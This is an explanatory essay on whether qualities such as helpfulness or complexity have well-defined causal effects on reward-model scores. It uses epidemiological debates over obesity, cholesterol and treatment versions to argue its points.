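# Whether abstract qualities of a response, such as helpfulness or complexity, are well-defined causes of reward

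## The question and the ideas it needs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Companies that build AI assistants use reward models to train them. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Researchers usually describe a reward model by the qualities that go with a high score, saying that it rewards helpfulness, complexity or length. Some now quantify this and call the result a causal effect. Statisticians have long argued, mostly about medicine, over whether such loosely specified factors have causal effects of a definite size. Much, but not all, of that argument applies to reward models.

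The claim that a model "rewards helpfulness" may mean that helpful responses score higher on average than unhelpful ones, or that making a response helpful raises its score. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose a reward model gives one point to every long response and none to any short one, and that in a collection of responses, 80 per cent of the helpful ones are long but only 30 per cent of the unhelpful ones are. The helpful responses then score half a point higher on average, but correcting the errors in a short response doesn't change its score if it stays short.

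Real data often don't settle which reading is correct. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses received higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 over 1,200 responses and above 0.5 within two of the prompt categories. The judges may have scored length itself, or longer responses may contain more flattery, since praise takes words. The correlation was negative in one category, which counts against a pure length bias, but the audit could not separate the two explanations because it did not hold length fixed.

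### How a reward model gets its scores

To build a reward model, a developer typically takes a language model and replaces the part that ranks possible next words with a part that outputs a single number, as *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for examining reward models, describes. The developer then trains it on human comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

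$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of zero predicts an even split, a one-point gap predicts that about 73 per cent of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a two-point gap predicts about 88 per cent. Only gaps between responses to the same prompt matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

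A developer may ask people to choose the more helpful response, but the training data include only which response they chose. What people say they value is a poor guide to what distinguishes the responses they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. In a survey before the ratings, these people gave helpfulness the highest mean importance of any attribute, 89.6 out of 100. But among responses to the same prompt, features that the survey had not asked about (length, formatting, the language of refusal) were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to match the surveyed attributes. These findings are associations, so they fall under the first reading. The finished reward model also depends on more than the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*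 (2026) traced some biases in reward models to the language models they were built from, and found that these biases persisted when the source and quantity of comparison data were the same.

There are practical reasons to find out what affects a reward score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts that in 2026 the company traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins partly to a reward signal that favoured creature metaphors, and then removed that signal. The signal was used to train a "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the mentions spread to other modes. A preference for needless length or confident wording is harder to spot in a transcript than goblins are. The scores alone do not reveal such a preference, because they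 show which response a model ranks higher but not which feature made the difference, as *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes.

### Treatments, outcomes and versions

Statisticians have a vocabulary for the second reading. A treatment is whatever has the effect one wants to measure, even if nobody administers it. For example, the treatment can be starting to breastfeed, with the infant's weight at three months as the outcome. Suppose one infant would weigh 6.0 kilograms if her mother started and 5.8 if she did not. These two weights are the infant's potential outcomes, and their difference, 0.2 kilograms, is the treatment's effect on her. Nobody can observe both weights, since her mother either starts or does not. Researchers therefore try to estimate the average treatment effect, the mean of these differences over many infants.

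The researchers cannot estimate the effect just by comparing infants whose mothers started with infants whose mothers did not, because the two groups of families may differ in income, health and much else. That comparison answers the first kind of question, about averages in two different groups. If the researchers could choose by lottery which mothers start, the groups would be alike on average and the comparison would estimate the effect.

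Even with a lottery, the calculation needs a condition called consistency, which means that the outcome observed for someone who had the treatment equals her potential outcome under that treatment. This sounds like a tautology, and researchers disagree about whether it is an assumption at all. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) explains how it can fail. The treatment that researchers have in mind when they ask the question may differ from what happened in the data. For example, a hospital may adopt a programme but carry out only half of it. The same problem arises for the untreated, because "no programme" could mean a specified alternative or whatever each hospital ordinarily does.

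Breastfeeding shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Mothers who start breastfeeding differ in how long they continue, whether they supplement with other milk, and whether they feed at the breast or with a bottle. Goetghebeur and colleagues use this example in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* and call these differences multiple versions of the treatment. If the infant above would weigh 6.1 kilograms if her mother breastfed exclusively for three months, but 5.8 if she did so for only a week, then "her weight if her mother starts" has no single value, and neither does the effect of starting.

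Different versions of a treatment cause no problem if they all lead to the same outcome, so nobody needs to record which chair the mother sat in. Statisticians call the assumption that this holds treatment-variation irrelevance, and Miguel Hernán and James Robins adopt it as a default in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Another textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), requires treatment levels to have no ambiguity "at least for the outcome of interest", since a treatment can be well defined for one outcome but not for another. By the same reasoning, an attribute of a response could have a well-defined effect on one reward model's score but not on another's.

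### Replacing a text and changing an attribute

An attribute is a quality that one ascribes to a response as a whole, such as its length, complexity or helpfulness. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, treat attributes as treatments and write the average treatment effect on the reward as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

$X$ is a prompt drawn at random from some collection. $Y(1)$ is the response to it as it would be with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ is the response as it would be without. $R$ is the reward model, so $R(X,Y(1))$ is the score it gives to that prompt with that response. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the collection. (Statisticians usually write $Y$ for the outcome; here $Y$ is the response and the outcome is the score.) The first reading has a formula of its own:

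$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y) \mid W=0\big]$$

where $W$ is 1 for responses that have the attribute and 0 for those that lack it, and the vertical bar means "among". This one compares different responses with each other. The formula for the effect compares each response with an altered copy of itself, and Reber and colleagues require the two copies to be identical in everything but the attribute.

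Causal effects are easier to measure in reward models than in infants, because an ordinary reward model computes its score from only the exact prompt and the exact response. (A model that first writes out an assessment with some randomness in the wording may give the same text different scores on different runs.) If $y$ and $y'$ are two particular texts, the effect of replacing $y$ with $y'$ is $R(x,y') - R(x,y)$, which anyone with access to the model can find by running it twice. Both potential outcomes can be observed, so random assignment and averaging over many cases are unnecessary. Consistency holds trivially because an exact text has only one version.

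In one example from Reber and colleagues, a response says that potatoes, tomatoes and several other vegetables "are popular choices", and an altered copy says they "are unpopular choices". A reward model called ArmoRM scored the original 0.109 and the altered copy 0.090. For that model and prompt, the replacement has a well-defined effect: it lowers the reward by about 0.019.

Knowing how one exact text affects reward is of little use, because researchers want conclusions that apply more widely and there are far too many possible texts to test them all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar begin their analysis of human preferences by treating exact texts as the treatments. They find that they cannot generalise to new texts this way, because people have compared only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. So they assume that a smaller set of underlying features determines the reward, and analyse those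 features instead. Researchers who speak of helpfulness or complexity make a similar move, which lets them generalise but raises the question of whether such qualities are well-defined causes.

The formula requires $Y(1)$ to be a single text, but many texts fit the phrase "the same response, but more complex". One has longer sentences, another has technical terms, and another has an extra qualification in every paragraph. Each text has an exact score, so replacing the original response with it has an exact effect. If those effects agree, any of the texts can serve as $Y(1)$. If they disagree, "the effect of making this response more complex" has no value until someone specifies which text they mean or how to average over the candidates. Helpfulness has the same problem under the imaginary reward model that scored only length. Correcting a figure makes a short response helpful without changing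 its score, while adding a worked example to the same response makes it both helpful and long, which raises the score by a full point.

Reber and colleagues have a language model supply the missing text by rewriting the response to switch the attribute and then rewriting it back. In one of their samples, the sign of the effect depends on the text chosen. The original is an odd sentence saying that one cigarette is equivalent to "enjoying" about one cigarette a day, which they count as positive in sentiment and which ArmoRM scored at 0.0494. Of two versions they count as negative, the one that drops "enjoying" scored slightly lower, at 0.0477, and the one that replaces it with "suffering from" scored higher, at 0.0524. This shows that two texts with the same attribute label can score above and below the original, but the differences are tiny and come from one sentence, so they are no evidence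 about how ArmoRM treats sentiment in general.

### Three doubts that are easy to run together

One might object that, in the cigarette example, the sentence without "enjoying" is neutral and was labelled negative only because there were just two labels. This objection is about vagueness, which means that competent readers have no settled way to say whether a text has the attribute. Reber and colleagues met the same problem with neutral questions. One response asked whether the user wanted clothes folded to "the same size", and after two rewrites for sentiment it contained the words "annoyingly the same size". They checked for such cases by eye and used only datasets in which they judged the attribute well defined throughout. The right remedy for vagueness is a better definition or a narrower choice of texts.

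A different doubt is that there are several ways to change an attribute, and they can affect reward differently even when the attribute is precisely defined. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters, which is a precise measure. But a writer can double the count by adding evidence, adding examples or saying everything twice, and there is no reason to expect a reward model to score the three results alike.

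*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) discusses a close parallel from epidemiology, a study of 76,362 nurses. The study measured "social integration" by adding up scores for four items: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Nurses in the top quarter of the index had a rate of coronary heart disease about 21 per cent lower than those in the bottom quarter. When the items were examined separately, only frequent attendance at services was associated with the disease; the other three showed almost no association. Two nurses could gain the same number of points, one by attending services and the other by making friends, but the data give no reason to expect the same benefit. VanderWeele allows that the associations may have other explanations, but concludes that one should be wary of assuming that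 social integration has a well-defined effect, even though the index itself is clearly defined. The remedy here is to show that the different ways of raising the score have the same effect, or to specify which way is meant.

The formula also requires changing the attribute while holding everything else fixed, which may not be possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness. A complete answer usually needs elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, and the two effects cannot be separated using data that contains almost none of them. This is a practical obstacle, since a writer could produce the missing texts on request. Other attributes, such as helpfulness, seem to pose a harder problem. A response becomes more helpful by becoming more accurate, clearer, fuller or better suited to the person who asked, and if all of those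 must stay the same, it is hard to see what is left to change. Defining helpfulness differently or choosing different edits would not solve this, because the problem is the requirement that everything else stay fixed. The researcher has to replace that requirement with a list of what may vary.

The literature on reward models does not always distinguish between a quality whose meaning is vague and one that can be changed in several ways. Reber and colleagues write that "ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable in causal inference", citing Hernán, and then explain the ambiguity as subjectivity in what helpfulness, complexity and sentiment mean. They propose giving the language model that rewrites responses a clearer instruction, such as asking for a response that is more helpful because it provides additional relevant information. This reduces the vagueness but excludes most other ways of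 being helpful, so the resulting estimate is the effect of adding information. Whether it applies to helpfulness in general depends on how the excluded edits would have scored.

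## Obesity and mortality: must a cause come with a way of changing it?

Epidemiologists have argued since at least 2008 about what a numerical estimate of obesity's effect on mortality means. Many studies measure obesity by body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and count anyone with an index of 30 or more as obese. They compare death rates at different values of the index, and many have reported a strong effect. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that such studies violate consistency, the requirement that observed outcomes match the corresponding potential outcomes.

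The effect on a man of having a body mass index of 30 rather than 20 is the difference between two potential outcomes, whether he would die within, say, ten years at 30 and whether he would at 20. The studies don't specify an intervention that would take him from 30 to 20. He could eat less, exercise more or take up smoking, which tends to lower weight. Any of these might bring him to exactly 20, but they also affect his heart and lungs in ways unrelated to weight, so he might survive if he exercised and die if he smoked. Whether he would die at 20 would then depend on how he got there, so the effect of being at 30 instead would have no single value.

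Hernán and Robins make the same argument about weight gain in *Causal Inference*. Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40 in two otherwise identical universes. In one he exercises less and has a fatal heart attack at 49. In the other he eats more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. People can gain or lose weight only by changing something else, which may also affect the heart directly. A weight-loss pill would not raise this problem, because a person can choose to take a pill.

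One might hope that a study with no stated intervention still estimates some rough, blended effect of obesity. Hernán and Taubman deny even this, because the missing intervention also undermines two other conditions that causal estimates need. Exchangeability means that the people who had the treatment would, without it, have had the same average outcome as the people who went without, and the other way round. A lottery produces exchangeability. Researchers who have no lottery look for it within groups of people who are alike in certain measured characteristics, such as age and income. Positivity means that every such group has some chance of receiving each treatment value:

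$$\Pr[A=a \mid L=l] > 0$$

Here $A$ is the treatment, $a$ is any of the values being compared, $L$ stands for the measured characteristics, and $l$ is any combination of their values that occurs in the population.

Researchers who haven't specified how people lose weight don't know which characteristics to measure. If the intervention is exercise, they need to record whatever affects both how much people exercise and how long they survive, perhaps bad joints or long working hours. If it is diet, they need a different list. Positivity is hard to check for the same reason, since a man who cannot walk has no chance of losing weight by running but may well lose it by eating less. *Causal Inference* adds that simply comparing obese and non-obese people at age 40 implicitly imitates an experiment in which obese people drop to a body mass index of 25 overnight, which nobody would propose openly.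 Hernán and Robins suggest at least imagining a trial in which people's index falls by 5 per cent each year. That trial is possible, but it still doesn't specify how people lose the weight.

### When to stop specifying

Hernán extended the argument in a 2016 paper, *Does water kill?*, which takes its example from the London cholera epidemic of 1854. John Snow deduced that the water was killing people, but "does drinking water kill?" is a poor causal question. In *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for a reading group, Lundberg (2019) describes how Hernán refines it. He specifies first that the water is fresh, then that the person drinks a swig of it, that it comes from the Broad Street pump, and that they drink it between 31 August and 10 September. He then adds a comparison with people who drink all their water from other pumps, and finally the condition that the drinker doesn't start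 rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. Each detail removes a way the answer could have been different. The comparison matters as much as the other details, because someone who drank no water would die too.

Hernán advises specifying the treatment further "until no meaningful vagueness remains", where vagueness is meaningful if resolving it one way or another would change the outcome. A study of running has to specify how often, how long and how hard people run, and what they would otherwise do with the time, but not whether they run clockwise round the park. *Causal Inference* says that we don't know for certain whether a treatment is specific enough. Experts agree that it is, based on what they currently know, and they may be wrong, for instance if leaning to the right, as clockwise runners do, turns out to be harmful. The stopping rule therefore depends on prior beliefs about causes,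 but it isn't circular, because one can have good evidence that direction doesn't matter before knowing how much running helps.

Hernán and Robins acknowledge that under this rule, once researchers have specified when people change weight and by what procedure, they are measuring the effect of the procedure rather than the effect of obesity. They suggest that researchers who can't specify an intervention should settle for prediction. Obesity predicts death, which helps to identify people at high risk, but a predictor need not be a cause. Carrying a cigarette lighter, for example, predicts lung cancer without causing it. On his university web page, Hernán gives "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" as an example of a question that people take for granted but that isn't a good scientific question.

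The objection does not apply to every outcome. Suppose we ask whether obesity makes employers who see an applicant's photograph less likely to offer an interview. The employer reacts to how the applicant looks, so it may not matter whether the weight came from overeating or inactivity. Obesity could then have a well-defined effect on interviews even if its effect on heart attacks is ill-defined.

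### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal diagrams, thinks this confuses a cause with the means of producing it. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, uses structural causal models. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of the other variables it responds to. The operation $do(X=x)$ deletes the equation for $X$, sets $X$ to $x$ and leaves every other equation alone. Pearl describes it as the minimal intervention needed to make $X$ equal $x$, neutral between the ways that could happen.

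A made-up model shows how this gives a single answer where Hernán and Taubman find several. Let $E$ be 1 for people who exercise and 0 for others, let $S$ be 1 for smokers and 0 for others, and let risk be the percentage chance of dying within ten years:

$$\text{index} = 30 - 5E - 5S$$

$$\text{risk} = 0.5 \times \text{index} - 2E + 6S$$

A woman who neither exercises nor smokes has an index of 30 and a risk of 15 per cent. If she takes up exercise, her index falls to 25 and her risk to 10.5 per cent. If she takes up smoking instead, her index also falls to 25 but her risk rises to 18.5 per cent. Hernán and Taubman would therefore say that her risk at an index of 25 is undefined. Pearl's operation ignores the first equation, puts 25 into the second and keeps her exercise and smoking at zero, which gives 12.5 per cent. No diet or training programme would do exactly this to her, but Pearl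 considers that irrelevant. In an earlier version of the argument, on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2015), he writes that the intervention is not undefined or vague just because "we, mortals" cannot carry it out.

This definition also implies consistency. Consider a woman who already exercises, with an index of 25 and a risk of 10.5 per cent. Setting her index to 25 changes nothing, so her risk stays at 10.5 per cent, and her potential outcome equals her actual one. The same holds in any structural model. Pearl therefore calls consistency a theorem, and says it looks like an assumption only to people who identify "had her index been 25" with some action that would make it 25. *Causal Inference* agrees that philosophers who define counterfactuals by the closest possible world do not have to assume consistency, since the closest world to the actual one is itself. But Hernán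 and Robins point out that for people who did not have the treatment, the closest world in which they did is always somewhat vague.

Consistency is thus a theorem if the potential outcome refers to what would happen under Pearl's operation, but an assumption that can fail, and that someone has to argue for, if it refers to what would happen under some real way of reaching an index of 25. The practical difficulty remains on either definition. Lundberg notes that Pearl's approach would treat smoking and exercise as confounders, common causes of weight and death that a researcher must adjust for. In the invented model, suppose that half the people with an index of 25 exercise and the other half smoke. Their average risk is 14.5 per cent, half a point below that of people at 30. If instead four in five smoke and the rest exercise, the average is 16.9 per cent, and being thinner looks harmful.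 Neither comparison gives Pearl's effect, which is a reduction of 2.5 points in both populations.

Adjusting for exercise and smoking means comparing people with the same habits but different body mass indexes. The invented model has no such people, because habits alone determine the index, so positivity fails. Real people differ in weight for many other reasons, so real data may allow the comparison, but the researcher then has to assume that those other reasons affect mortality only through weight, if at all. Pearl's operation makes the question definite but doesn't make the data more informative, so his reply leaves this part of Hernán and Taubman's objection about exchangeability and positivity unanswered.

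Pearl also argues that requiring a named intervention would rule out causes that nobody doubts. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, ties the pressure of a gas to its volume, temperature and amount, so pressure can change only if at least one of the others does. Each of those changes may have side effects, as diet and exercise do, but people still speak sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. Pearl says the requirement would also rule out blood pressure, since its effect on any organ depends on how one changes it, yet doctors measure it and discuss its consequences without first agreeing on which drug would be used to change it.

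Gas pressure is a convincing example because it has a definition in physics (the rate at which molecules transfer momentum to a wall), and that rate has the same effect on the wall however it came about. Blood pressure is a weaker case against Hernán. *Causal Inference* allows that researchers studying changes in blood pressure caused by drugs may be willing to assume that the choice of drug doesn't matter. On that view, blood pressure is a well-defined cause to the extent that drugs producing the same change in it have the same effect on the outcome, which researchers can check by comparing drugs.

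Pearl also explains why it is useful to know the effect of a state. Researchers can vary cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but they still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because the answer holds across cultures in which people respond differently to advertisements. If smoking had no effect on cancer, he argues, raising cigarette taxes to prevent cancer would be pointless. This follows if the taxes affect cancer only through smoking, but a tax that also made people poorer, or paid for hospitals, could change cancer rates anyway. Knowing the effect of a state helps predict the effect of a policy, but one also needs to know what else the policy does.

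Pearl concedes that some instructions leave open what to do, such as "paint the wall red or blue" or "exercise at least half an hour each day". Under his definition these produce a range of values, which only further assumptions can reduce to one. He also accepts that the body mass index is a coarse proxy, and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. If so, the concession applies to the index, because two people of the same height and weight can carry very different amounts of fat and muscle. "Set the index to 25" is therefore more like "paint the wall red or blue" than "set the pressure". In the invented model, setting the index gave a single answer only because the equation for risk contained the index itself. A more realistic equation would contain fat, muscle and so on, and the index would be just a variable computed from them.

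### Does the intervention have to be feasible?

In a separate dispute among epidemiologists, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) criticized the "restricted potential outcomes approach" in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. They attributed to Hernán, VanderWeele and others the view that epidemiologists should study only causes with well-specified interventions that people can actually carry out. They replied that moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, heat waves cause deaths, and mutations cause drug resistance, though nobody can manipulate these causes. What people can do also changes over time. Doctors held that high cholesterol caused heart disease long before statins gave them an effective treatment, and it would be odd to say that it became a cause only when statins arrived.

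Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) answered in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that this misstates the view, under which interventions should ideally be specific but need not be feasible. They cite a study of how many deaths in intensive care would have been avoided if patients had caught no infections in hospital. The researchers estimated this number although no known measure prevents every such infection. *Causal Inference* supports this reading, since it says that the effects of genetic variants were well enough defined before anyone could modify genes.

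Daniel and colleagues also distinguish the claim that an exposure causes a disease from the claim that it raises the risk by 20 per cent. They would find it very strange to deny that sex or race can be a cause in the first sense. A percentage requires much more care, because readers must agree on what the world would be like if the exposure were different. This distinction removes much of the disagreement about obesity. If every way of becoming obese shortened a man's life, but some by one year and others by up to six, then obesity would shorten his life without there being a single amount by which it did so. Researchers could still report the range, or an average over the ways in which people actually become obese, although that average would change if people's habits did.

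VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues had already protested in a letter that they required interventions to be well defined but had never required them to be feasible. In *Authors' Reply to*, a response to that letter and two others, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) welcomed the clarification but said that it left "intervention" undefined. Hernán and Taubman had offered an hour of exercise a day as a well-defined intervention. Broadbent and colleagues saw no reason to think this was better specified than having a body mass index of 35 rather than 25, because different kinds of exercise affect the body differently. They asked why a researcher who may imagine changing someone's exercise and nothing else may not imagine changing the obesity itself.

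Their point about exercise is right, and later statements from the other side effectively accept it. One example is the list of details that *Causal Inference* requires for running. A more general example is the definition that VanderWeele (2018) proposed in response to their complaint, in *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework*. The letter's *eAppendix* (2018) states it in full. For a given outcome and population, a hypothetical intervention that sets $X$ to $x$ is well defined if, for each person, the fact that $X=x$, together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature, entails a single value of the outcome (or a single probability distribution over its values). The definition doesn't mention human action, which VanderWeele explicitly says is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is easy to imagine one genetic variant being different and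 the rest of the universe the same, even if no one can alter the variant. Taking a pill is an action, but the intervention is ambiguous if taking the pill in the morning has a different result from taking it in the evening.

VanderWeele's example of an ambiguous state is the temperature in a town. For it to be 40 degrees instead of 30, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might have to differ too, and they could differ in many ways, with different consequences. Pearl objects that his operation holds all those things at their current values and changes only the temperature. By VanderWeele's own standard, this makes the effect well defined, because it specifies which state of the universe one has in mind. But it doesn't make the effect relevant to any actual hot day, when the wind and the neighbouring towns would be different as well. The dispute continues, and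 *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) examines how the assumption of well-defined interventions fares in applied research.

### Policies and states

Hernán and Pearl disagree mostly because they are asking different questions. Hernán asks what would happen if people tried to change obesity. An estimate of obesity's effect is of little use for this unless it specifies how obesity is changed, because people have to choose a method and the result depends on which one they choose. Pearl asks what obesity does to the body. That question has an answer even if nobody can change obesity, and he is right that much of science consists of such answers. But it has a definite numerical answer only if the outcome responds to the state as described. Gas pressure meets that condition, but body mass index probably doesn't, since it is hard to see how an artery could respond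 to a ratio of weight to squared height.

These issues are easier to separate in reward models than in bodies. Researchers can score any exact text they like, so feasibility, exchangeability and positivity are no obstacle. The remaining question is whether the score responds to the attribute as described. Complexity is not a separate input that one could set while leaving the text alone, so "make this response more complex" is a partly specified action in Pearl's sense. A network might be an exception if it computes something close to length internally and bases its score on that. Changing that internal quantity would then be the kind of operation Pearl describes. The existence of a word for the attribute doesn't show that a particular reward model works this way, so researchers would need evidence about that model.

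## Total cholesterol and heart disease: when a summary variable has a definite effect

Total cholesterol, like the body mass index, is a defined variable, meaning that people compute it from other variables. It is easier to analyse than the body mass index because its parts are simpler. Blood carries cholesterol in different kinds of particles. On the usual account, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) promotes heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) helps to prevent it. Doctors once measured only the total. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that when researchers put patients on diets meant to raise or lower total cholesterol, a higher total reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others.

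*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a small numerical model of how this can happen. A diet changes total cholesterol by changing LDL, HDL or both, and different diets change them in different proportions. Spirtes and Scheines call an instruction such as "set total cholesterol to medium" an ambiguous manipulation, because several combinations of LDL and HDL would satisfy it. They invented the numbers, so their argument does not depend on medical opinion about HDL.

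### One total, two risks

In the model, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high. 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, so the share with low HDL and high LDL is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
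| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose we ask what the risk would be if everyone's total were medium. If everyone had high HDL and low LDL, it would be 0.1. If everyone had low HDL and high LDL, it would be 0.8. For comparison, the risk in the population as it stands is

$$0.48 \times 0.4 + 0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8 + 0.08 \times 0.3 = 0.484$$

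One way of making total cholesterol medium therefore cuts the risk by nearly four fifths, and the other raises it by about two thirds. The 0.484 doesn't help us choose between them, because it is the risk if nobody intervenes.

A researcher with survey data might look instead at the people whose total is already medium. Their risk is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8}{0.12 + 0.32} = \frac{0.268}{0.44} \approx 0.61$$

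This describes that group correctly, but neither combination of HDL and LDL carries a risk of 0.61. The number is an average of 0.1 and 0.8, weighted 3 to 8 because the two combinations happen to occur in that ratio. If half the population had high HDL instead of a fifth, the average would be 0.38, although cholesterol would affect the heart as before. An intervention would produce a risk of 0.61 only if it created the two combinations in the same 3 to 8 ratio.

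### Four possible answers, and the one a trial gives

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer the question. The most informative, if one knows nothing more about the intervention, is to give all the possible results, 0.1 or 0.8. A researcher could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching a medium total. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a new drug works through HDL, and a 30 per cent chance that it works the other way, would predict a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. This prediction depends on beliefs about the drug as well as facts about cholesterol. A more cautious researcher could answer "can't tell". The fourth option is to report one possible value, say 0.1, without indicating that there are others, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading.

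A randomized trial produces the misleading answer. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a drug that gives everyone high HDL and low LDL, and record only total cholesterol and heart disease. Everyone in the treated group has a medium total, and 10 per cent develop heart disease, against about 48 per cent of the untreated group. Random assignment has made the groups comparable. A larger trial would narrow the margin of error around 10 per cent, and another team using the same drug would get the same result. The researchers might then conclude that a medium total protects against heart disease. If a doctor acted on this by prescribing a different drug, which produced a medium total through low HDL and high LDL, 80 per cent of patients would develop heart disease.

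The researchers could not detect this problem from the trial data, a point Spirtes later repeated in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Random assignment ensures that the groups are alike before treatment, but it doesn't reveal which components of total cholesterol the treatment changed. The trial does support a conclusion about the drug.

### When only the total matters

Spirtes and Scheines then change the risks. Heart disease now has a probability of 0.1 when the total is low, 0.8 when it is high, and 0.3 when it is medium, whichever kind of cholesterol is the high one. "Set the total to medium" still leaves open what to do to HDL and LDL, but every way of doing it gives a risk of 0.3. They call such an effect determinate. The condition for it is

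$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{HDL}, \text{LDL}) = P(\text{disease} \mid \text{total})$$

for every combination of HDL and LDL. In words, once you know someone's total, finding out how it divides between HDL and LDL tells you nothing more about their risk. Statisticians say that the total screens off its components from the outcome. (The probabilities have to be the risks that would follow from setting HDL and LDL. In this model they equal the risks in survey data, because no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and the heart.)

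A parcel's weight is likewise the sum of the weights of the things inside it. Many different combinations of things weigh two kilograms, and the postage is the same for all of them, but the recipient's pleasure depends on which things were sent.

Whether total cholesterol has a definite effect also depends on the outcome. The model includes an illness called Disease 1, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL. Even with the revised risks, setting people's total to medium could produce either rate of Disease 1, depending on their HDL. The total therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but not on Disease 1.

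Because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, it can also be used to detect the ambiguity in survey data. Under the original risks, by my calculation from the model's figures, heart disease affects about 36 per cent of people with a medium total who have Disease 1 and 77 per cent of those who don't, so something besides the total must matter. Under the revised risks, the rate is 30 per cent in both groups. Spirtes and Scheines show that methods for inferring causes from survey data can use such independences to recognise when the observed risk at a given total is also the effect of setting the total to that level. The same check would fail among the treated people in the trial, because the drug gave them all the same combination.

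These methods usually assume that independences in the data come from the structure of causes and not from a coincidence between numbers. Determinacy seems to need such a coincidence, since two different combinations must carry exactly the same risk, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the assumption. If risks were drawn at random from a continuous range, an exact match would have probability zero, which suggests that determinate effects should be very rare. But a researcher who knows how the outcome comes about can have good reason to expect one, because some mechanisms respond only to a sum. For example, a kilogram of books and a kilogram of shoes cost the same to post because postage depends only on total weight.

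### Building the summary from its effects

Spirtes and Scheines start with a familiar summary and ask whether its effect is determinate. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, work in the other direction. They start with exact states and put two of them in the same group only if setting either one would give the same probabilities for every outcome:

$$i_1 \sim i_2 \iff P(j \mid \text{set } i_1) = P(j \mid \text{set } i_2) \ \text{ for all } j$$

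Here $i_1$ and $i_2$ are exact states of the cause and $j$ is an outcome. Each group becomes one value of a new, coarser variable, and the way the groups are defined makes setting that variable unambiguous. In the original example, the four combinations of HDL and LDL form four groups, because their risks of heart disease (0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3) all differ. With the revised risks, they form three groups, which correspond exactly to low, medium and high total cholesterol.

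Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on simulated neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar in the image made the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made them fire in a rhythm with the same probability. The method recovered four groups of images from 10,000 images and the simulated responses: those with only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both bars, or neither.

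They call "show an image with a vertical bar" an ambiguous manipulation with respect to the pulse, since the probability of a pulse is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and zero if it doesn't. The ambiguity arises when the experimenter chooses a new image rather than editing an existing one. Adding a vertical bar to a particular image, and changing nothing else, doesn't change the probability of a pulse, so the edit has a definite effect of zero. This edit is possible because the bars are separate parts of the image. Total cholesterol has no corresponding edit, because it cannot change unless HDL or LDL does.

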